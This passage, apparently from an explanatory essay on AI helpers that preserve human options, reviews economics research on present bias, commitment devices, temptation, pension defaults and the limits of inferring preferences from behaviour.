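Foresight without a lock can make things worse. Suppose the account also allows a withdrawal in March, worth 35. A naive person in March compares 35 with half of 100, waits, and then takes the 60 in June. A sophisticated person knows they would take the 60 in June, so they compare 35 with half of 60 and take the 35 immediately. The same reasoning can repeat back through many periods, and O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a slight present bias can then leave a sophisticated person much worse off. Foresight does help with jobs that are unpleasant now and beneficial later, such as writing a paper, because the person realizes how long a delay would last. A helper that teaches people about their weaknesses without giving them a way to act on what they learn may therefore leave some of them worse off.

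### Temptations that people resist

A tempting option can harm a person even when they turn it down. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes someone who decides in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch but knows they will crave a hamburger by noon. Because resisting the hamburger takes effort, they would prefer a vegetarian restaurant to one that serves both, even if they would order the same meal at either.

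Gul and Pesendorfer give each option x two values. One, u(x), is how good it is by the person's settled judgement, and the other, v(x), is how tempting it is. A menu A is worth

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where each maximum covers everything on the menu. The person chooses the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference between the temptation value of the most tempting option and that of the option they choose.

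Let the vegetarian meal have u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger u = 4 and v = 3. With both on the menu, the person picks the vegetarian meal, because its u + v is 10 and the hamburger's is 7. The menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7, and removing the hamburger raises this to 10. If the craving for the hamburger is stronger, with v = 8, the person picks the hamburger, because its u + v is now 12. The menu is then worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

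In the first case, the person orders the vegetarian meal every time, whether or not the hamburger is on the menu. A helper that records what people choose will therefore find nothing wrong, and the person's success rate cannot show that removing the hamburger would help. The formula also implies that only the most tempting option matters, so if a menu has two equally tempting desserts, removing one does not help. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might instead add up, a possibility their axioms rule out.

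Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, looked in a laboratory for people who want a temptation removed even though they expect to resist it. Participants first stated whether they wanted a story to be available to read during a tedious task. A random mechanism then determined whether they got what they asked for, so some people who had asked not to have the story had it anyway, and Toussaert could see whether they read it. Between a quarter and a third of participants fitted the pattern. A story is a mild temptation, so the share could be quite different for cigarettes or gambling.

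### Emergencies and the price of a lock

A lock can be costly if circumstances change. Suppose that, with probability q, an emergency in June makes the savings worth 180 instead of 60. Without a lock, the person withdraws in June whatever happens. By their January weighing, which treats June and December alike, they can expect

(1 − q) × 60 + q × 180 = 60 + 120q.

With the lock they get 100. The lock is therefore better only if q is below 1/3.

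The lock also harms anyone who didn't need it. A person with b = 1 would have waited in ordinary years and withdrawn in emergencies, for an average of 100 + 80q. A helper may not know whether a person is present-biased. If it puts the chance at r, and a biased person has b = 0.5, the lock does more good than harm on average only when r exceeds 2q/(1 − q), which is 22% when q is 10% and 50% when q is 20%.

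*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a more general version, in which a person divides a sum between spending c now and saving k for later. Only that person learns how much they need the money now, θ, and only at the moment of choice. The earlier self wants to maximize θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the values of spending and saving. The later self, who decides, maximizes θU(c) + bW(k). Because no outsider can check θ, a contract that allowed more spending in cases of need would give the later self a reason to exaggerate. The earlier self can therefore only rule out some ways of dividing the money.

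Amador and colleagues show that the best restriction always includes a minimum level of saving. Dividing the later self's formula by b shows that a later self with need θ makes the same choice as an earlier self with need θ/b. Suppose b is 0.5 and needs range from 1 to 3. A later self with a need of 1.2 spends as much as the earlier self would choose to spend with a need of 2.4, which could be genuine. A later self with a need of 2 spends as if the need were 4, which is outside the possible range. The earlier self would never want to spend more than a need of 3 justifies, so by its standard a minimum level of saving can rule out that spending without any loss.

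The stronger the present bias, the higher the minimum should be. When the bias is weak, a minimum is the only restriction needed for almost any distribution of needs, and the person can otherwise divide the money as they like. This suggests a helper should usually lock part of someone's savings and leave the rest alone.

When the choice is all or nothing, as in the savings example, a fee can do better than a lock. Suppose there is a fee of 11 for withdrawing in June. In an ordinary year the person compares 60 − 11 = 49 with 50 and waits. In an emergency they compare 169 with 50 and withdraw. By the January weighing, the account with the fee is worth 100 + 69q, which beats the lock whenever emergencies are possible and beats an open account if q is below 78%. The fee still destroys some value in every emergency. Amador and colleagues had concluded that the best restriction never needs to destroy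 value when there are only two levels of need. Ambrus and Egorov corrected this in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showing that such "money-burning" can be part of the best contract and can even fall on the people with the greatest need.

The fee has to be more than 60 − 100b, and the person may not know their b. Someone who believes their b is 0.55, when it is really 0.5, will think any fee above 5 is enough. If they choose 6, then in June they compare 54 with 50, withdraw, and pay the fee. They end up with 54, when they would have had 60 without any contract.

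### How a better option can stop people acting

Some harmful options are not tempting in the usual sense. In *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000), a person can do one of several tasks, once, and must choose which to do and when. Suppose there are two tasks. Task A takes no effort and yields 11 in every later period. Task B takes 40 units of effort on the day it is done and yields 20 in every later period. The person has a present-bias factor b = 0.6 and a discount factor δ = 0.9, and wrongly believes that they will have no present bias from tomorrow on.

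At δ = 0.9, a yield of 1 in every later period is worth 9 before applying b. If A is the only task, doing it today is worth 0.6 × 9 × 11 = 59.4 and doing it tomorrow is worth 53.5, so the person does it today. If B is also available, doing B today is worth 0.6 × 9 × 20 − 40 = 68, which beats A. But doing B tomorrow looks better still, at 0.6 × 0.9 × (180 − 40) = 75.6, because the effort is then in the future. So the person waits, makes the same comparison each day, and never does either task.

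O'Donoghue and Rabin apply this to retirement savings. Someone with $10,000 in an account that pays 1% could easily move it to one that pays 6%. Because the decision is important, they plan to look for an account that pays 6.2%, but they keep putting off the search and leave the money where it is for years.

Higher stakes don't reliably fix the problem. With δ = 0.8, the person in the example does A at once. If both tasks yield twice as much, the person plans to do B instead but never does it. If the yields double again, the person does B at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that adding an option never causes this kind of endless delay in a fully sophisticated person, but that for anyone even slightly naive, some option would.

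A helper would do better to remove the chance to wait than to remove B. If the helper removes B, the person does A, which is worth 99 if we leave b out of the calculation. If the offer ends today instead, the person compares 68 for B with 59.4 for A and does B, which is worth 140 without b. The person would probably refuse such a deadline if asked, because they expect 75.6 from waiting and only 68 from acting now.

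### What people did with locks and penalties

Economists have offered people real commitments in several field experiments. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen clients an account that paid the usual interest but blocked withdrawals until a date or an amount that the client had set. After a year, savings in the group assigned to the offer had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. That gain was only about $8 per person, or 2.7% of an average household's monthly income.

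The bank would release the money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move, if the client brought documents. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months, so they did not become an easy way to avoid the restriction. They would not help with an urgent need that the client could not document, which is the case Amador and colleagues worry about. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions suggested present bias were more likely to accept the account, as we would expect if they foresaw their own behaviour. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant.

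Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account in which they deposited money for six months and then took a urine test. They got the money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. Only 11% accepted. If the offer affected only those who accepted, it raised their success rate by about 27 points.

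Even so, 66% of those who accepted failed the test. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary from a research network that promotes such trials, adds that deposit collectors also visited some smokers frequently, and that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the visits. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online, and that Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

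John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines, all of whom received a savings plan for an upcoming expense. John then offered half of them an account that committed them to regular deposits, with a penalty of their choice if they defaulted. Another quarter were offered a withdrawal lock like the one in the earlier savings experiment, and the rest were offered neither. John, writing earlier as Hofmann, explains that falling three deposits behind closed the account and triggered the penalty, which went to charity.

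The table compares the four offers. The last column averages over everyone who received an offer, including those who turned it down.

| Study and restriction | Accepted | Followed through | Average effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues, withdrawal lock | 28% | 50% deposited again after opening | 411 pesos more saved after a year |
| Giné and colleagues, deposit lost on failing a test | 11% | 34% passed | 3 percentage points more passed |
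| John, regular deposits with a penalty | 27% | 45% completed the plan | 429 pesos more saved by the goal date |
| John, withdrawal lock | 42% | 21% deposited again after opening | 148 pesos more saved by the goal date |

All four offers improved the average outcome, but in three of them most of the people who accepted did not follow through. In the deposit plan, the 55% who defaulted paid between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Among the clients in the earlier experiment who had locked their money until it reached a chosen amount, only 6 out of 62 reached that amount within a year. In John's experiment, clients who set such a goal and then stopped depositing could not withdraw their money unless they reached the goal, and the bank's fees on inactive accounts could eventually use it up.

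John suspects that most defaulters chose too small a penalty, like the person in the savings example who set the fee at 6. More than half of the defaults came right after the account opened, whereas defaults caused by bad luck would have been spread more evenly over the months. People whose survey answers showed both present bias and an awareness of temptation were less likely to accept, but those who accepted chose larger penalties and defaulted less often. This fits the theory that people with partial foresight are most at risk, but the survey measures are indirect, and John also considers other explanations, such as overoptimism about income and pressure from the marketers. Defaulting also doesn't prove that a person was harmed, since some people may have gained from trying.

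*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports the most awkward evidence, from an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. The researchers offered contracts to go more and contracts to go less. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. A person who struggles to get to the gym has no use for a contract to go less, so much of the demand for contracts to go more probably came from something other than a wish for self-control, such as confusion or a wish to please the experimenters.

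Carrera and colleagues also found little connection between accepting a contract and either actual or perceived present bias. Giving people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency over time reduced demand for the contracts, although the simplest theory predicts an increase. Their model implies that offering the contracts left people worse off on balance, and that paying a fixed amount for each visit would have changed attendance just as much at a lower cost to society.

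The same alternative works in the savings example. If someone adds a bonus of 21 in December, the person in June compares 60 with half of 121, which is 60.5, and waits. They can still withdraw the full 180 in an emergency. The bonus keeps the person to the plan without removing an option, but someone has to pay for it.

### Chosen, endorsed and imposed restrictions

The experiments show that a helper cannot treat people's acceptance of a restriction as proof that they want it, because people do not always foresee their own behaviour. Many of John's clients chose a contract that they might well have rejected had they known how they would behave under it. Conversely, a naive procrastinator would turn down a deadline that they would later be glad of. A helper therefore has to ask whether people endorse a restriction, meaning that they would approve of it if they knew how they would act with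 and without it.

Endorsement is harder to observe than choice, but a helper can look for signs of it by showing people their own record before making an offer. If demand then falls, as it did at the gym, some of the earlier acceptances were probably not endorsements. The helper could also ask people whether they want to renew. John let clients with the deposit plan sign up in advance for a second round, and their responses suggested that a significant share had accepted the first contract by mistake. Renewal is an imperfect sign, since people may decline because they have already met their goal.

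Offering a lock also affects a person's options differently from imposing one. In January, the 100 in December is available to the person but not usable, because they would empty the account in June, which leaves only the 60 usable. If the bank offers a lock and the person foresees emptying the account, they can get either amount by accepting or declining. Ignoring delay and mistakes, their goal-attainment power rises from zero to one bit. If the bank imposes the lock, they can get only the 100, and their power stays at zero. The offer adds nothing for a person who doesn't foresee emptying the account, because they see no reason to accept it. A helper would be most tempted to impose a lock on these people, but whether outsiders may restrict someone for their own good is a separate question.

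The model in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* cannot settle whose preferences should count. Amador and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies to a parent who values a child's schooling more than the child does. The best rule is then a minimum amount of schooling, under the same conditions that favor a minimum level of saving. But the best rule here is the one that is best by the parent's preferences, just as the savings version uses the earlier self's. The model shows how to satisfy those preferences efficiently, but gives no reason to put them ahead of the child's.

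### Which self the options belong to

The person wants to lock the account in January but wants it open in June. Many economists treat the person at each date as a separate self with separate preferences. By the June self's preferences, the lock removes one of two usable options and makes the person worse off by 10, because that self values the 100 in December at only 50 and gives up 60 in June. By the January self's preferences, the lock makes the person better off by 20. The December self wants the 100. A helper that wants to preserve the person's options has to decide which self's options it means.

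O'Donoghue and Rabin favour what they call the "long-run perspective", which is what a fully informed person would wish for their future behaviour as a whole. In practice this means leaving b out of the calculation, mainly because a person who compares June with December in January has nothing immediate to gain in either month, so their comparison is not biased towards either.

But a person's earlier self doesn't automatically have authority over the later one. In the version of the example with a March withdrawal, the sophisticated March self empties the account for 35, and nobody would defend that choice just because March comes before June. People also make plans in moments of guilt or enthusiasm, as with many New Year's resolutions. Even a calm January self doesn't feel June's hunger or pay June's bills, and may underestimate both. The June self knows things the January self could only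 guess at, and some of what looks like weakness may be a reasonable response to them.

The number of selves who gain or lose from the lock depends on how we count them. If we count the January, June and December selves, two gain and only the June self loses. We get different totals if we count one self for each day, or only the selves who have a decision to make, and it is hard to see why any of these totals should settle the matter.

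Gul and Pesendorfer avoid the conflict by assuming that the person's preferences never change. In their model, the craving at noon burdens the same person who planned lunch in the morning, so removing the hamburger clearly benefits them. The benefit is not clear in a model with separate selves, because the self at noon wanted the hamburger. Both models predict the same behaviour when a temptation is too strong to resist, so a helper could watch someone give in repeatedly without learning which model describes them correctly.

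Another approach is to approve a restriction only if every self gains from it. One example is a deadline for the procrastinator, who would otherwise do nothing forever, even though each day's self would prefer to have done task B on the first day. Another is a lock from March to December for the sophisticated saver who would otherwise have taken the 35. The March self gets half of 100 instead of 35, and the June and December selves get something instead of nothing. In these cases a helper doesn't have to choose between the selves.

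However, the test is too strict to be the only one. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare a task that costs nothing and yields 1 per period with one that costs a trillion and yields 1.01. The first is plainly better unless the person hardly discounts the future. But every self after the first day prefers the second, because it gets the extra 0.01 without bearing the cost. A helper who needed every self to agree therefore couldn't rule out the second task, even for someone with no present bias.

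When the selves do disagree, a helper can look for a restriction that leaves the later self a way out. Suppose the person can ask to empty the account at any time, but the money arrives a month later. In an ordinary June, both outcomes are then in the future, so the person halves the value of each, compares 30 with 50, and leaves the account alone. If there is an emergency and the money would still be worth 150 a month later, they compare 75 with 50 and ask for it. The delay works only if the extra weight on the present fades within a month, and it doesn't help someone who needs the money that afternoon.

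## Options that are open but go unused

People leave many options unused even though nobody has restricted them. Suppose the heating comes on every evening unless the person at the panel presses a button to stop it. Someone who would prefer a cool room may never press the button because they keep putting it off, don't notice it, or think it moves the blind. The cool room is available in all these cases, and channel capacity counts it in full. But the remedy depends on the cause. A helper could change the default for someone who keeps putting it off, point out the button to someone who hasn't noticed it, or explain what it does to someone who has misunderstood it.

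### When doing nothing decides

A default is the outcome a person gets by doing nothing. Much of the evidence on defaults comes from the 401(k), a retirement account that American employers offer. Employees pay in a share of their salary, and the employer often adds to it. Under opt-in enrolment, employees have to sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs everyone up at a set contribution rate, and employees can change the rate or opt out.

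Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that participation was significantly higher among employees who joined a company under automatic enrolment. Many of them kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination few earlier recruits had chosen. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, summarise this and later studies as showing that automatic enrolment can raise participation among new recruits by more than 50 percentage points, and that about three-quarters of participants keep both default settings at first.

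The gap in retirement plan participation between employees hired before and after automatic enrolment narrows with time. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, an overview from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives figures for one firm. Among employees hired before automatic enrolment, participation was about 25% after one month, 55% after two and 80% after twenty. Among those hired after it began, participation reached about 100% by month 34.

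Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, examined how much automatic enrolment and automatic yearly increases in contributions raise saving in the long run. They studied nine firms that had introduced one or both, and compared 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. A simple projection from the first year suggested that the new defaults raised saving by 2.6% of income, but the full calculation gave 0.6%. Employees who had to opt in caught up over time, and many people left before they were entitled to keep all of the employer's contributions. When people left a job, they cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts.

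The calculation covers only nine firms and assumes that people behave the same way in every later job. Still, it suggests that an opt-in default delays saving more often than it prevents it, although the delay can start again with each new job. Employees also don't always keep the default, and in a larger group of 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first automatic increase. Some of the cashing out also happened by default, because an employer could close an account holding less than $1,000 and post the employee a cheque without asking.

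### How long a default lasts

Employees have the same choice of contribution rates and funds whether they are enrolled automatically or have to sign up. The default only determines which of those options take action to get. Suppose switching away from the default takes half an hour, and someone who wants to switch has a 3% chance of doing so in any month. The chance that they still have the default after n months is 0.97ⁿ, which is 69% after one year, 48% after two and 16% after five. On average, their savings follow the default for 1/0.03, or about 33 months, before they make the half-hour change.

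These figures are close to real ones. Carroll and colleagues report that the median employee typically takes more than two years to leave a default rate of 2% or 3%, though some of those who stay are presumably content with it. Many people would change jobs before they changed their rate. In one large set of plans that Choi and colleagues cite, 52% of new employees had left their jobs within three years.

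Whether a helper that sets a default has preserved the alternative depends on how soon the person needs it. In the example, someone who wants to leave the default has an 84% chance of doing so within five years but only a 31% chance within one. If an option counts as usable when the person has at least a 50% chance of taking it in time, the alternative is usable for a long-term plan but not for next year's rent. A helper that only checks whether the opt-out form still works will miss this difference.

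Non-obstruction compares how well people would do with and without the helper. Switching a plan from opt-in to automatic enrolment makes it harder for some people to stay out, and switching back makes it harder for others to join. Oddly, a strictly non-obstructive helper would therefore have to keep whichever default it found, even one chosen carelessly.

### Requiring a choice

An employer can also require everyone to choose instead of setting a default. Until November 1997, a large American financial company gave new employees a form asking whether they wanted to join its 401(k) and told them to return it within 30 days. The form came in a packet with legally required forms. Employees who ignored it faced no penalty and stayed out of the plan, but only about 5% failed to return it. The company then replaced the form with telephone enrolment, so new employees had to call if they wanted to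 join.

Carroll and colleagues compared people who started at the company in the first seven months of 1997 with those who started in the same months of 1998. The 1997 group had to choose on a form whether to enrol in the plan, while the 1998 group had to ring up to enrol. Three months after starting, 69% of the 1997 group were in the plan, compared with 41% of the 1998 group. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 after three and a half. The company changed other features of the plan when it dropped the form, but Carroll and colleagues think these changes made enrolling more attractive to the 1998 group, so the form's true effect was probably larger.

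The deadline doesn't seem to have made people careless. On average, they chose contribution rates similar to those comparable employees in the later group reached after thirty months, and their choices showed no more unexplained variation. The people who joined because of the form therefore probably wanted to save, and the opt-in default had been delaying them.

Goal-attainment power can compare the three arrangements. Suppose there are two possible goals, being in the plan and being out of it, with ζ = 2 and γ = 0.99 per month. Someone who has to act to leave the default again has a 3% chance of acting each month, which makes the attainability of the alternative

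0.99 × 0.03 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.75.

If nobody leaves a default by mistake, and a required choice takes effect after one month, the scores are as follows.

| Arrangement | Attainability of being in | Attainability of being out | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 0.75 | 1 | 0.64 bits |
| Automatic enrolment | 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 bits |
| Required choice, β = 5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 bits |
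| Required choice, β = 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.60 bits |

The two defaults get the same score because the measure counts both goals equally, even if nine employees in ten want to be in the plan. Requiring a choice scores higher than either default only if people choose correctly at least 89% of the time. At β = 2 they choose correctly 88% of the time, so a default scores slightly higher.

Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, requiring people to choose is best when they want different things and tend to procrastinate, and a default is best when most people want the same thing or know too little to choose well. They therefore favour asking employees how much to save but giving them a default fund to save it in.

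Their model also shows that a mildly unsuitable default can be worse than a terrible one. Suppose the effort of changing a default varies randomly each month between 1 and 3 units, and the person has a present bias of b = 0.5. If they lose 4 units a month under the default, they change it at once and lose 2 units of effort on average. If they lose only 1 unit a month, they wait for an easy month and lose 2.7 units on average, including the effort and the delay. So a helper can't assume that a default is safe because it is only slightly wrong for everybody.

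### Not worth the trouble, or not noticed

Some people may have good reason to leave a default alone. Choi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which a switching cost of $250 helps explain why employees keep the default under either kind of enrolment. New employees often leave before they can keep the employer's contributions, so they have little to gain from acting quickly, whichever default they start with. If this is right, much of the inaction in pension plans is sensible because little is at stake.

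If people weigh the effort of acting against the benefit, they should act sooner when the default suits them badly. At the company that dropped its form, the employees who eventually chose higher contribution rates had generally signed up sooner, which is some evidence of this.

Medicare Part D, the public scheme that covers prescription drugs for older Americans, provides a stronger test. It assigns low-income members who don't pick an insurance plan to a random one, which may or may not cover their medicines well. In *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023) found that members were almost as likely to stay passive when the plan suited them badly as when it suited them well, even if they ended up taking substantially less medication as a result. This is hard to describe as a decision that switching wasn't worth the trouble.

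When the scheme changed people's default from one year to the next, over 90% went along with the change. This suggests that members had not stayed because they had grown used to their plan, since people attached to their old plan would have taken steps to keep it. An early summary of the project, *Who Makes an Active Choice?* (2020), reports that only 16% of members chose a plan when they first qualified, and that a third of those with an assigned plan had switched out of it after five years.

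The few active choices that people made looked largely random. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the variation to passing changes in the same person's attention, so a helper would do better to raise the question more than once than to sort people into the attentive and the inattentive. If each notice has a one-in-five chance of reaching someone while they are paying attention, independently of the others, five notices will do so at least once for 67% of people.

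Drawing people's attention to an option may not be enough to get them to use it. Carroll and colleagues looked at what happened after researchers mailed a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees who had not joined their company's plan. Of the 123 who replied, and so had thought about the subject, 3.3% joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't reply. The 3.3% is only four people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%, but even at 8%, more than nine in ten people would not have joined after the reminder.

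Making the task easier worked better. Some employers sent employees a card with a contribution rate and a fund already filled in, so they only had to sign and post it. Others offered a web page where employees chose a rate and could accept a ready-made mix of investments. These methods raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points. Everyone could still choose any other rate or fund in the usual way, so a helper can make one option easier to use without removing the rest.

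### Wrong about what an action does

A person can notice an option, want it and act promptly, and still miss it because they are wrong about how to get it. Suppose someone believes that the lamp button works the fan and the fan button works the lamp. At β = 2, they act on this belief 88% of the time, so they get what they want only 12% of the time. Being more careful lowers their success rate, to below 1% at β = 5. If a helper tells them which button is which, and they believe it, their success rate rises to 88% at β = 2 and 99% at β = 5. The panel and its channel capacity of 1 bit stay the same, but at β = 2 the person's goal-attainment power rises from −5.1 bits to 0.63 bits.

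Defaults can themselves create false beliefs. Madrian and Shea concluded that part of the effect they found came from employees who mistook the default for investment advice. Carroll and colleagues point out that after the company began enrolling employees automatically, even those it had not enrolled this way moved money towards the default fund. A note saying that the fund was not a recommendation might have made the other funds more usable without harming anyone who liked the default.

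To correct a false belief, a helper must first find out what it is. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer people's mistaken beliefs about how a system responds. They assume that a person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, but works out the value of each action from their own beliefs about the system. The method uses the person's actions on tasks with known goals, and searches for the beliefs that make those actions most likely. A single task isn't enough, because if we only ask someone to light the lamp, any press fits the belief that every button lights the lamp. Asking them to start the fan as well helps to rule that belief out.

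They tried the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the game that Du and colleagues later used to test their copilot. The players' actions best fitted a belief that the game was slower than it really was, and players seemed to underestimate gravity. The software then worked out what each player expected an input to do and chose the action that would come closest to doing that in the real game. Players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. However, the craft also flew 30% more slowly with this help, which by itself could make landing easier, so the better results don't prove that the software had inferred the players' beliefs correctly.

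Reddy and colleagues changed the game's responses to fit the player's belief, without changing the belief. On the panel, this would mean swapping the wires behind the two buttons. This helps as much as an explanation does until the person reads the manual. Their success rate then falls back to 12%, because the panel now fits a belief they no longer hold. The method assumes that beliefs stay fixed, which is reasonable for a short game but much less so for a device someone uses for years. An explanation remains useful as people learn, and it still works if the helper breaks down.

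Explanations have limits too. People may misunderstand or distrust them, and a pilot who learns that gravity is stronger than it seems still has to react in time. A translator may help the pilot more in that case. On teaching, Reddy and colleagues cite Anna Rafferty and co-authors, who inferred students' misconceptions from their actions in educational games and used those misconceptions to generate personalised hints.

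### Paying to keep doors open

People also make the opposite error and work to keep options they have little use for. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had people play a computer game with three rooms. Each player had 100 clicks. A click inside any room paid a random sum averaging 3 cents, and moving to another room used up a click without paying anything. For half the players, the doors to the other rooms shrank with every click and vanished for good after 15 clicks without a visit.

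Players switched rooms 16.7 times on average when doors could vanish and 7.5 times when they couldn't. Since every room paid the same on average, they would have earned most by staying in one. By that standard, players whose doors could vanish gave up 14% of their possible earnings, and the others gave up 8%. Some of the switching was reasonable, because players had to find out what the rooms paid. But in a second experiment, the difference persisted when players had practised first, and when they knew that the rooms had equal averages. It also persisted in a third experiment, where some players paid an extra 3 cents for every switch.

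A fear of losing flexibility could still explain the result, so Shin and Ariely let some players reopen vanished doors for free. A door that can always be reopened this way gives a player the same freedom as one that never closes. These players still switched 10.4 times, compared with 6.1 for players whose doors never vanished and 12.8 for players whose doors vanished for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that people dislike seeing an option disappear, regardless of what they might have done with it. The groups were small and each player had only a few dollars at stake, so it is uncertain how strong the tendency is in larger decisions.

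A helper therefore shouldn't take people's efforts to keep an option as a direct measure of what the option is worth to them. If the diner would pay 50p a day to keep salad on the menu, but the restaurant has just announced that it will drop salad, part of the 50p may reflect a reluctance to see it go. The helper could ask diners with similar tastes, at a restaurant that has never served salad, what they would pay to add it. If they would pay much less, the 50p probably overstates how much having salad matters. However, losing an option does distress people, and a helper may have reason to spare them that distress even when they would never have used the option.

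The fact that people don't use an option is equally poor evidence that it is worthless. Many of the employees who stayed out of their pension plan would have joined if somebody had made them decide, and some Medicare members kept plans that left them with less medicine. A helper that removed any button nobody had pressed for a month would take away buttons that people wanted but had not got round to using, and anyone who knew the rule would start pressing buttons just to keep them.

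## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a person's mistakes

A helper that only watches people may never learn whether they leave an option unused because they don't want it or because they keep failing to take it. Suppose someone plans each afternoon to study but watches television on nine evenings out of ten. Two explanations fit this behaviour equally well. They may want television on those nine evenings, despite their plans, and do what they want every time. Or they may want to study every evening and manage it only one evening in ten.

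The competent viewer and the struggling student have very different options. Suppose the only two possible goals are an evening of study and an evening of television, and delay is ignored. The competent viewer can attain either goal whenever they want it, so their goal-attainment power, with ζ = 2, is log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. The struggling student can always watch television, but when they want to study, they manage it only one time in ten. Their power is therefore log₂(0.1² + 1²), or about 0.01 bits.

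Removing the television would take a full bit from the competent viewer but only about 0.01 bits from the struggling student, as long as the student then studied. A tiny gain to someone else could therefore justify removing the student's television. A timer that locks the television on request would add nothing for the competent viewer, but it could give the struggling student almost a full bit.

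### Why ignoring goals does not avoid the problem

Heitzig and Potham's robot relies on a model of the human, even though it does not guess what anyone wants. This model contains a planner, the process that turns a person's goals into behaviour, including their skills and flaws. The helper in our example needs to know what would happen if the person wanted to study tonight, not whether they want to. What would happen is different for the competent viewer and the struggling student.

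The difficulty comes from three claims:

1. Which options are usable depends on what the person would do for each goal they might have.
2. Observation shows only what they do with the goals they actually have.
3. Any behaviour fits any goal under some planner.

If these are all true, observation alone cannot settle which options are usable.

Even if we knew a person's actual goal for certain, their behaviour would not show whether they could achieve a different one. Suppose we know that someone wants to watch television every evening, and they do. Their power is 1 bit if they would succeed in studying whenever they wanted to, and 0 bits if they would always fail. Their past evenings give no evidence either way, because they have never tried to study.

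Some measures, such as channel capacity and effective empowerment, don't need a planner. Channel capacity is 1 bit for both the competent viewer and the struggling student, and effective empowerment is 0.47 bits for both. These measures work without a planner because they don't distinguish between people who get what they want and people who don't. Any measure that does, including non-obstruction, needs one.

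### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour fits any goal. They describe a person by a planner p and a reward function R, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, p(R). An observer can therefore explain a person's policy π by any pair for which p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows all of π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer cannot help.

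Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, choose the planner that produces π no matter what reward function it receives. In our example, this planner produces television on nine evenings out of ten whether the person wants to study, watch television or learn the trumpet. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward function.

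Acting under this uncertainty can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. The observer can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour.

They also describe three simple pairs that fit any behaviour, which they call degenerate. The table lists these pairs and shows how much power a person with each planner would have in the study example.

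| Reward function | Planner | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Produces the observed behaviour for every goal | −0.29 bits |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 bit |
| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Minus infinity |

In the first row, the person wants nothing and would watch television on nine evenings out of ten whatever they wanted, so the sum of squares is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. In the second row, the person wants what they do and is perfectly competent. In the third, they dislike everything they do and always pick what they like least, so they could attain neither goal. Each pair fits the observed evenings perfectly, but the scores are very different.

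Any sensible explanation of someone's behaviour has an opposite that fits equally well. If the pair (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is a planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, because the two reversals cancel out. For example, turning on a lamp fits both a person who wants light and acts on it and a person who wants darkness and reliably does the wrong thing.

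A milder ambiguity remains even when we know the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that many reward functions produce the same behaviour, so no amount of data can tell them apart. For example, if we ignore delay, a bonus for entering the kitchen and an equal penalty for leaving it cancel out for anyone who goes in and comes out again. Extra information can remove this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions one sufficient condition, which is knowing some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state.

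A helper that ignores goals can also ignore this milder ambiguity, because it doesn't need to infer the reward function. But it does need to know the planner, so it still faces the more serious problem.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest theory that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do, does not work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it, a standard measure called Kolmogorov complexity.

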